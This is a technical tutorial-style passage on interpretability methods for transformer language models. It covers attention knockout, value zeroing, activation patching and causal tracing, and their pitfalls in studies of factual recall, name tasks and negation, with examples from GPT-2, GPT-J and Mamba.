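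The heads also worked largely independently. The sum of their separate indirect effects was within 11.3% of their joint effect in every model. This was not true of the individual entries of the vectors at the occupation word, which Vig and colleagues call neurons. On the simpler prompts about nurses and other occupations, the neurons' separate effects in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, while changing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues attribute this gap to synergy between neurons. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because effects that add up in logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to roughly 54 without any synergy.

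### Carrying the answer, steering attention and suppressing a rival

A large effect does not reveal what an edge contributes. The most obvious contribution is the answer itself. In the prompt about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found three heads at "to", which they call *name movers*, that give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An edge of this type has a direct effect, raising the logit of "Mary".

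Other edges carry a signal that affects where later heads attend. Four heads, which Wang and colleagues call *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for the subject, "John"), read mainly from the second "John" and write to the residual stream at "to". The name movers compute their queries from that stream, and the signal makes them attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with those from a prompt in which Mary gives something to John. On average, the logit for "Mary" had been 3.55 higher than the logit for "John", and after the replacement it was 3.16 lower. The name movers still copied a name, but now from the first "John". An edge from the second "John" can therefore be essential to the answer "Mary" without carrying that name.

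An edge can also help an answer by lowering the logit of a competing answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but the model repeated the false statement in 96% of cases. Two heads in the last two layers, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), read mainly from the position of "Google" and lowered the logit of "Google", rather than reading "Apple" from the position of "iPhone".

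Ortu and colleagues then changed a single edge in each of the two heads, the one from the false answer to the prediction position. They multiplied its attention weight by 5 after the softmax, which left all other weights unchanged. The true answer now beat the false one in 50% of cases instead of 4%. Switching off both heads reduced the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. The logit difference rises equally whether "Apple" gains or "Google" loses, so one has to look at the two logits separately to see how the heads work.

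*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the analysis in GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia 6.9B and confirmed that the true answer gains because attention heads suppress the false one. But *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that these heads suppress copying in general, so they would also work against a true statement in the prompt.

Evidence from ordinary text supports that reading. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 on a replica of GPT-2's training data. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. In the prompt about Mary and John, the name movers are about to copy the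 correct word, "Mary". L10H7 and L11H10 read from "Mary" and lower its logit, and noising their direct routes to the output makes the model favour "Mary" more strongly.

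## Blocking connections to see what the prediction loses

Noising and denoising take their replacement vectors from a second prompt. *Attention knockout*, which Geva and colleagues introduced to study factual recall, needs only the original one. It removes chosen attention edges from the model and measures how much the prediction suffers. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the steps are:

1. Run the model and record the probability of "Apple".
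2. Choose the edges to block. The sources might be "Beats" and "Music", the destination "by", and the edges those of every head in layers 20 to 28.
3. Run the model again, setting the scores of these edges to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions.
4. Let everything else respond to the change, and compare the new probability of "Apple" with the old one.
5. Move the window of layers up by one and repeat.

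Plotting the loss against the position of the window shows in which layers the prediction depends on those edges. A knockout measures a total effect because later layers respond to it. Like noising, it starts from the clean run and so tests whether the edges are necessary. Unlike patching one edge's vector, a knockout also changes the head's other edges.

### How a knockout changes the remaining edges

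Suppose a head gives one source the weight $a$ and copies the content $v$ from it, and the head's total output is $o$. The other sources contribute $o - av$ between them, and their weights add up to $1-a$. When the blocked edge drops out of the softmax, the remaining weights have to add up to 1 again, so each of them is its old value divided by $1-a$. The new output is therefore

$$o' = \frac{o - av}{1-a}$$

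and subtracting the old output gives the change:

$$o' - o = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - v)$$

The effect of a knockout thus depends on the difference between the source's content and the head's whole output. *Value zeroing*, an alternative method, sets the source's value vector to zero and keeps all the weights, so it simply subtracts $av$. The example with three sources, in which the head adds 1.3 to the answer's logit, shows how far the two can diverge:

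| Source | Weight | Content | Output after knockout | Output after value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1.86 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |

Blocking A leaves an output of 0.25 instead of 0.1 because C's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.25. B contributes nothing to the output, but blocking it raises the output to 1.86 because A's weight rises to 0.86. Blocking C also raises the output slightly, even though C's contribution was positive. The output is a weighted average, and C's content of 1 is below the original output of 1.3, so removing C raises the average.

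If $v = o$, the knockout changes nothing. This would happen if A, B and C all had a content of 1.3, even though blocking A removes 60% of the head's attention. So a knockout with no effect doesn't prove that the edge carried no information, since the remaining sources may hold the same information.

A large effect doesn't prove that the edge carried anything either, because the edge may connect to a sink. In the earlier example, the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a content of 0, so blocking it multiplies every other weight by ten and brings the head's output from 0.13 back to 1.3.

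The formula also covers several edges into the same destination if $a$ is their total weight and $v$ is their weighted average content. At least one source must remain for the softmax to normalize. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares deleting tokens from a long context with and without rescaling the remaining weights. Rescaling could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needed to keep its loss low, though the benefit varied between models. With rescaling, the attention output changes little when the deleted and retained tokens have similar average values, even if the deleted tokens held much of the attention.

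Knocking out every head for every predicted word takes many runs. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect from gradients, in models that describe images. It replaces the content in the formula with the gradient of the word's logit with respect to each attention weight, and keeps the division by one minus the blocked weight. The estimates ranked heads almost exactly as real knockouts did, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 in each of six models. This comparison used the logit read right after the head's own layer, so it didn't test how later layers respond.

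### Knockout and value zeroing in practice

The choice between value zeroing and knockout can matter a good deal, although Geva and colleagues describe them as having effectively the same blocking effect. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed the difference in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* by applying both edits to a start marker in π0.5, a transformer that plans a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction. Like a sink, the marker draws much attention and has a small value vector.

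Blocking attention to the marker changed the planned movements by a median of 0.036, measured as a root-mean-square difference in normalized units. Zeroing the marker's value changed them by 0.238, but replacing it with the marker's value from another scene changed them by only 0.003. The plan depends on the marker having a value, but hardly on which scene that value comes from. Fesser and colleagues found that for do-nothing sinks in vision transformers, blocking attention had a larger effect than zeroing the value, so neither method consistently changes the output less.

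A large change in output doesn't necessarily make performance worse. With the marker's value set to zero, the robot completed 140 of 250 simulated tasks, up from 107. In a second run, the gain was only 6 percentage points. Blocking the attention produced no clear change in the success rate.

### How facts reach the prediction position in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues tested the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 1,209 factual prompts and the 28-layer GPT-J on 1,199. They took the prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts about people, places and products, and kept only those that the model completed correctly. They blocked connections into the prediction position across nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

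Blocking the edges from the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest losses in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the edges from the other words, which express the relation ("is owned"), lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the losses in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the prediction position before information about the subject. This order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

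To find out which part of the subject matters, the researchers blocked every subject position except one. In GPT-2, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when the subject's last token was blocked, and usually did not fall when that token was the one left unblocked. In "Beats Music is owned by", the important source would be "Music", the last token of the subject.

Part of the 60% loss is unrelated to the subject. Blocking the first position of a prompt hurt the prediction whatever word was there, and the subject comes first in many prompts. When the researchers left the edges from the first position open, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks for subject and relation still appeared in the same order.

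Renormalisation is a likely explanation. If a head gives the first position a weight of 0.56, the average for GPT-2's sink, blocking that position multiplies everything else the head copies by about 2.3. A knockout does this to every head in nine layers at once.

### The three-step account of factual recall

The knockouts show which edges matter but not what information they carry. To find out, Geva and colleagues projected intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary by scoring them with the unembedding matrix as if they were final vectors. They used these projections and further interventions to describe recall in three steps.

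**Facts about the subject build up at its last position.** At each layer, the researchers took the 50 highest-scoring tokens for the vector at this position and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at this position cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, one component of an MLP update in layer 20 of GPT-2 gives high scores to tokens such as "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS".

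The earlier of the two peaks in the knockout curves shows information about the relation moving to the prediction position. Replacing the vectors at relation positions with versions from earlier layers did relatively little harm, so these vectors seem to hold the needed information from almost the first layer.

**Attention heads at the prediction position extract the answer from the subject.** The researchers counted an *extraction event* whenever the highest-scoring token in an attention layer's update was the token that the model finally predicted. At least one such event occurred in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Knockouts then showed which sources extraction depends on:

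| Positions blocked | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All others, including the prediction position itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All others, except the prediction position | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the prediction position | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Blocking attention to either the subject or everything else cuts the share of prompts where GPT-2 extracts the answer to about 30%. The share is still 44.4% when GPT-2 can attend to only the subject's last token and the prediction position.

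Heads do more than copy an already prominent answer. At extraction events, the answer's average rank among tokens was about 1,000th in the subject's vector, and first after the attention layer had processed that vector. Some heads seem to store the relevant facts in their own parameters. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose value and output matrices turn one of the subject's token embeddings into a vector with the answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 does this for the subject "iPod Classic" and the answer "Apple".

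So the lookup for "Beats Music is owned by" would happen partly in the MLPs at "Music" and partly in the heads that carry the result to "by". The knockouts support the order of events and the importance of the subject's last token. The claims about what the intermediate vectors encode are less certain, because projecting a vector onto the vocabulary only approximates its content, especially in early layers.

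A strong connection from the subject can also accompany a wrong answer. Geva and colleagues examined only correct predictions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the length of the vectors that subject positions add to the prediction position in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, these vectors were long for both correct answers and wrong answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject. They were consistently shorter for wrong answers unrelated to the subject.

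### Tests on later models

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 with Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba on 672 facts that all the models completed correctly. Mamba models have recurrent layers instead of attention, but their computation can be rewritten as a matrix whose entries give each token's influence on each later token. The researchers set chosen entries to zero. Since these models have no softmax to rescale the other entries, this is closer to value zeroing than to knockout in a transformer.

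In every model, blocking the subject's influence on the prediction position harmed the prediction most in layers somewhat past the middle. Three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral, both transformers, showed the same pattern. But GPT-2 depended on the relation in the earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. Blocking the first position did great harm in GPT-2 and in nearly all the Llama and Mistral models, but not in the Mamba models, as expected if the softmax causes this effect.

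An earlier study of Mamba seems to contradict the finding on relations. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) judged single connections too hard to cut, because each layer also mixes neighbouring tokens through a convolution followed by a nonlinear function. They instead blocked everything a token passes to all later tokens, in windows of ten layers. On 700 facts, blocking the relation in early to middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject hurt the prediction in the first layers and again in layers 43 to 48.

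Both studies may be right, because they blocked different connections. Endy and colleagues removed only the direct influence on the prediction position, while Sharma and colleagues also removed what the tokens in between would have received. For instance, the subject's first stage probably reflects the tokens within a name combining with one another.

The division of work between MLPs and attention may vary more across models than the importance of the subject does. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5 models, unlike in the GPT family, early attention layers have the strongest causal effects on recall.

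The account also applies only to facts the model has to retrieve from its parameters. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that supplied the answer, such as a dog's name. Blocking the prediction position's attention to "dog" in the question caused no loss in any five-layer window. Blocking its attention to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the answer in the prompt, but only in layers 23 to 27. The test had seven items, so the interval around that figure is wide (41 to 81%).

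The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid model, had no single edge to remove in the same experiment. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) handles this in Qwen3.5-9B by measuring what a group of tokens writes into the state, and uses weighted value vectors only in the softmax layers.

### Information that gets past a knockout

If we block the edges from "Music" to "by" in layers 30 to 38, "by" still has what it read from "Music" in layer 25. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and it is why they block a range of layers instead of one. Information may also have moved from "Music" to "owned", where "by" can still read it. A knockout therefore tests whether the model needs a particular connection in particular layers when information can still arrive by other routes.

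Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers, and larger windows lowered the answer's probability more. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the relation in a single layer had no noticeable effect, but blocking it across nine layers reduced the answer's probability by more than a third. Several layers apparently use the relation, and the others compensate when one is blocked, so an experiment that blocked only single layers would have missed the relation's role.

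Large windows also have drawbacks, because they locate the transfer less precisely and disable more of the model. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the smallest Mamba-1 model, and knockouts appeared to do much more harm there than in larger versions. With smaller windows, the smallest model's results looked more like those of the larger versions, so Endy and colleagues recommend using smaller windows for smaller models. Since the choice of window changes the size of the loss, a figure such as "up to 60%" means little unless the window is also reported, and comparisons between models with different numbers of layers are only rough.

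### Unnatural activations and redirecting attention to a sink

A blocked head may produce an output that it would never produce on ordinary text. Later layers have not learned to handle such inputs, so the prediction can change for reasons unrelated to the missing information. When Endy and colleagues blocked the final token's influence on itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for this and warn that any change after blocking could come from the model's unnatural state.

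Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, try to keep the model closer to its normal state. To switch off a head, they let the prediction position attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no meaning of its own. Heads often attend to these two positions anyway. In six language models, the two positions received between 63.9% and 79.5% of the prediction position's attention, averaged over all layers and heads.

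Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is technically a knockout of every other source; the difference is which edges remain. In the example with a sink of weight 0.9, blocking the sink raises the head's output from 0.13 to 1.3. Blocking A, B and C and keeping the sink lowers it to 0, the head's output when it has nothing to copy. However, the method can't isolate a single source, and it assumes that the first token's content is negligible. If the sink contributes a non-negligible vector, the method would amplify it.

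Zhou and colleagues used this method on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is". They counted an answer as correct if an animal like "dog" scored higher than one like "frog". Llama-3.1-8B answered only 50.5% of negated prompts correctly, compared with 95.2% of positive ones. Redirecting attention in a window around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so the prediction seems to depend on information that these layers move to the prediction position. Around layer 17 the same intervention improved accuracy, and in much later layers it made little difference.

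During these tests, the researchers kept the attention weights in all other layers at their original values, so later heads could not compensate by reading from different positions.

When they redirected attention in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. They conclude that the model handles "not" correctly at first, but that heads in later layers override this by promoting "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian". The gains may be somewhat too high, because they tried every starting layer on the same 648 prompts and reported the best result for each model.

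### Controls

Removing almost any part of a network may change its output a little. So to show that particular edges matter, a researcher also has to block comparable edges that shouldn't matter and compare the results. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) provides a good example of this comparison.

The researchers gave models questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, with "either" as a third option. Each question had a counterpart in which an unrelated identity replaced the related one. They measured how much the related identity's presence moved the model away from "either", averaged over 847 pairs of prompts. In each model, they picked two or three heads whose attention weights best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They then blocked the edges that carry information from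 "Feng Shui" to the related identity, "the Chinese person".

Blocking the edges weakened the effect by 12 to 24% in four models trained to follow instructions and by 9 to 17% in the versions without that training, so the same heads mattered in both. The effect was far smaller to begin with in the versions without that training, so the absolute reduction there was small.

One control blocked irrelevant edges in the same heads, the ones that carry information from "Feng Shui" to the unrelated identity. This strengthened the effect by 5 to 6% in the four instruction-trained models, so the damage from the main knockout can't come simply from disturbing these heads.

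For the other control, Floro and Benedetto drew 100 random sets of heads from the same layers of each instruction-trained model and blocked the related identity's edges in those heads. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and blocking the edges in the chosen heads did more damage than blocking them in any of the 400 random sets.

The random sets matched the chosen heads in number and layer but not in attention weight. Because of the factor $a/(1-a)$, if a random head gives "Feng Shui" a weight of 0.01, blocking that edge can hardly change the head's output, regardless of what information the edge carries. The chosen heads probably have larger weights on these edges, since the researchers selected them by their attention. A stricter control would block edges with the same total attention weight but irrelevant content.

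Wahba and colleagues come close to such a control. They blocked all attention to the image in the heads that their estimate ranked highest for a given word. This lowered the word's log-probability by 0.21 to 0.88 on one set of images and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another (a fall of 0.7 halves the probability). Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. They also blocked an equal number of heads chosen for giving the image the most attention. Averaged over six models, this removed more attention but had at most 37% of the effect of blocking the top-ranked heads, so the amount of attention removed can't explain the result.

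Another check is to change the edges gradually. Floro and Benedetto scaled the difference between a head's normal output and its output after the knockout, using factors from 0 (a full knockout) to 3. In four of the eight models, the effect of the related identity grew steadily with the factor. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the effect dropped substantially at a factor of 3, perhaps because such strong amplification is unnatural.

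A knockout that has no effect also needs a control, to show that the experiment could have detected an effect. Zheng and colleagues tested whether π0.5 depends on the first and last of the 50 steps in a planned movement, which attract extra attention. Blocking both changed the robot's success rate by only 3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the direction of their value vectors with the direction from another scene lowered it by 3.6 points. The same replacement at steps 2 and 3 lowered it by 28.4 points, so the test could detect an important token. The comparison isn't quite even, because the robot carries out only the first five steps before planning again and never performs the last one.

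## Restoring internal states to see where information sits

Knocking out the edges from "Music" to "by" tests whether the model needs those edges in certain layers, but it doesn't show which positions hold the information about Beats Music before or after those layers. Researchers find this with *activation patching* on the residual stream. They copy the vector at one position and layer from one run into another and measure how much the output changes.

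### Three runs and a grid

The method needs two prompts that differ in one detail and call for different answers. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". For the sentence about Mary and John, we can change the second "John" to "Mary". The corrupted prompt is then "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to", and the right answer is "John". The experiment takes three runs:

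1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves the residual-stream vector at every position after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the changed prompt, and the researcher records the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the changed prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the vector at one position and layer with the saved one. Later layers respond as usual.

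Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a grid of results. With 14 tokens and the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, that takes 168 patched runs. Each run is a denoising experiment on a single vector. Both prompts need the same number of tokens, or the positions won't line up.

To compare results between prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the recovered logit difference by the total that the corruption removed:

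$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 1.4 in the patched run, then $R$ = 4.9/7 = 0.7, so the patch restored 70% of the logit difference that the corruption removed. A negative $R$ means the clean vector made the answer worse.

We can fill in parts of the grid without running the model. The causal mask makes the vectors before the second "John" identical in both runs, so restoring them does nothing. Restoring the second "John" before the first layer undoes the change in the prompt, so $R$ is 1. After the last layer, $R$ is 1 for "to" and 0 for every other position. The grid is informative for the layers in between, where the information has to move from the second "John" to "to".

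### Reading a transfer off the grid

In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads, which carry the signal against "John" to the final "to", are in layers 7 and 8. With invented numbers, the grid might look like this:

| Restored position | After layer 3 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 | After layer 8 | After layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "to" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

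Restoring the vector at "John", the source, helps only if heads in later layers still have to read it. After layer 8 it is too late, because the heads in layers 7 and 8 have already copied the corrupted signal to "to", the prediction position. Restoring "to" after layer 3 is too early, because the clean vector there doesn't contain the signal yet and those heads will add the corrupted one. The effect of restoring therefore fades at "John" and appears at "to" over the same layers, which are where the transfer takes place.

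The grid doesn't show which edges carried the signal. The vector at "to" after layer 8 contains everything that heads and MLPs have written there, so restoring it doesn't reveal which heads brought the signal or whether it passed through "gave". A knockout can test each of these routes, but it may show no effect if another route is enough.

The information that patching reveals depends on the pair of prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) used pairs that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The answer is "Mary" in both, but patching the whole vector at the last token after layer 8 from one prompt into the other made GPT-2 small predict "John" in 54.8% of cases. If that vector had held the name "Mary", the patch should have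 made no difference. At this stage the vector mainly holds the position of the name to read, first or second, which is wrong for the other prompt because the names are swapped.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the grid for factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and called the method *causal tracing*. They studied the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of substituting another landmark, using ten noise samples per prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. On average, it lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

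Restoring a single vector brought the answer back at two sites. The *late site* is at the last token in the last layers, as expected. The *early site* is at the last token of the subject ("Needle" here, or "Music" in "Beats Music") in the middle layers. Restoring the vector there after layer 15 raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the 18.6 points that the noise had removed. The best layer varied between facts, and when Meng and colleagues picked it separately for each fact, the probability rose to 19.5%.

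These results don't show which part of the model put the information there, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring the outputs of ten attention layers around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

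They then restored the vector at the subject's last token but held the outputs of all MLPs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring vectors from higher layers still had most of its effect. So a clean early vector helps only if the middle MLPs can process it, whereas a later vector already contains what those MLPs added. Holding the outputs of the attention layers at their corrupted values instead produced no such change.

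From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up facts at the subject's last token and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Later knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues support the same order of events but suggest a larger role for the attention heads in extracting the answer.

The pattern is an average, and it has exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive position was "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX also showed the early site, but attention in the first layers at the subject's last token had a stronger effect than in GPT-2. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same for GPT-J and suggests that these layers assemble the parts of a name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*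 (2026) found both sites in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right, with MLPs again dominating the early site and attention the late one.

### How corruption and measure change the result

Noise turns the subject into an input that never appeared in training. Zhang and Nanda compared it with *token replacement*, which substitutes a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with token replacement, depending on the window size.

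One reason, apparently, is that noise disrupts more than the information the researcher meant to remove. In clean runs of the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers, which copy the answer to "to", gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). They then restored the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after replacement ($R$ = 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

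They recommend replacement where a suitable prompt of the same length exists. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. They don't conclude that results obtained with noise are false.

The choice of measure also affects which components are counted as important. Meng and colleagues tracked the probability of the answer, which can hide components that work against it. After replacement, GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a component could lower it by at most that much. Restoring head L11H10, which suppresses the correct name, lowered it by 0.022. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. L11H10 met this threshold when the effect was measured by logit difference, but not when it was measured by probability.

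The choice of measure also affects how much the subject's last token stands out. With replacement, the summed effect of MLPs at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

Restoring three, five or ten MLP layers at once produced a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, respectively. Restoring a window of layers can block corrupted information from re-entering between them, and the layers may also do something together that none does alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

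The choice of corrupted token determines which heads the experiment can find. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers in most variants of the experiment. Changing "Mary" and the first "John" to other names revealed all three with almost every technique, because the runs then had different names for these heads to copy.

Zhang and Nanda restored MLP and head outputs rather than whole residual-stream vectors, so these results weaken the evidence for a narrow band of MLPs more than the evidence for the early site. Geva and colleagues also found evidence for the subject's last token using knockouts, which involve neither noise nor restored vectors.

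### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts are stored.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing each fact works best in the layers where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

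Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little of the variation when they used other editing methods, other measures of success and other goals, such as erasing a fact. It explained the most in an artificial task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the correct answer despite a noised subject. Even there, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

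Tracing measures which vectors carry a fact during a run, while an edit tests where a change of weights can override the output. Since layers add to a shared stream, an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues therefore don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with identifying the right token position, because ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens. But their results show that a successful edit doesn't prove the fact was stored in the edited layer.

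### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism by which an edit or a patch can succeed in the wrong place. It concerns patches that replace only one direction of a vector instead of the whole vector. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input's value to the output. If we patch from a run with $x = 3$ into a run with $x = 1$, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes 2 + 1 = 3, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, a *dormant pathway* that the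 network never uses by itself, so it only appears to show where the network stores $x$.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small when they searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that would make the model confuse the two names. Patching the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's entire hidden vector, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also show that a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so ROME may work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

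Restoring a whole vector avoids this problem. In the small network, it would change $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 0, 3)$, and $h_2$ would stay at zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, warn more broadly that interventions often create vectors unlike any that the model produces naturally. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

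Grant and colleagues measured such shifts for three techniques that change part of a vector or rebuild it. The shift is harmless for most purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate neurons that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their patched vectors move from natural ones and to test each patch in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged language models, follows this advice, and its patches moved the model's vectors by at most 0.60 of the normal spread between prompts.

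However, a patch's distance from natural vectors is a poor warning sign that it succeeds through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which patches succeeded through them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the patches that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than the genuine successes were.

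Liu and Chen propose testing the later layers instead. They rerun the patched model while keeping each later MLP neuron at the last position within its range from normal runs with the same answer. If the answer depends on activity outside these ranges, the logit difference shrinks. In the unmodified models, all successful whole-vector patches passed this test. The test caught 80 to 94% of the planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of normal values. It doesn't cover pathways through attention. The failure to detect unusual combinations also matters for whole-vector patches, because a restored vector is natural on its own but may form an unnatural combination with the corrupted vectors around it.

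### Patching and knockout in the Laya encoder

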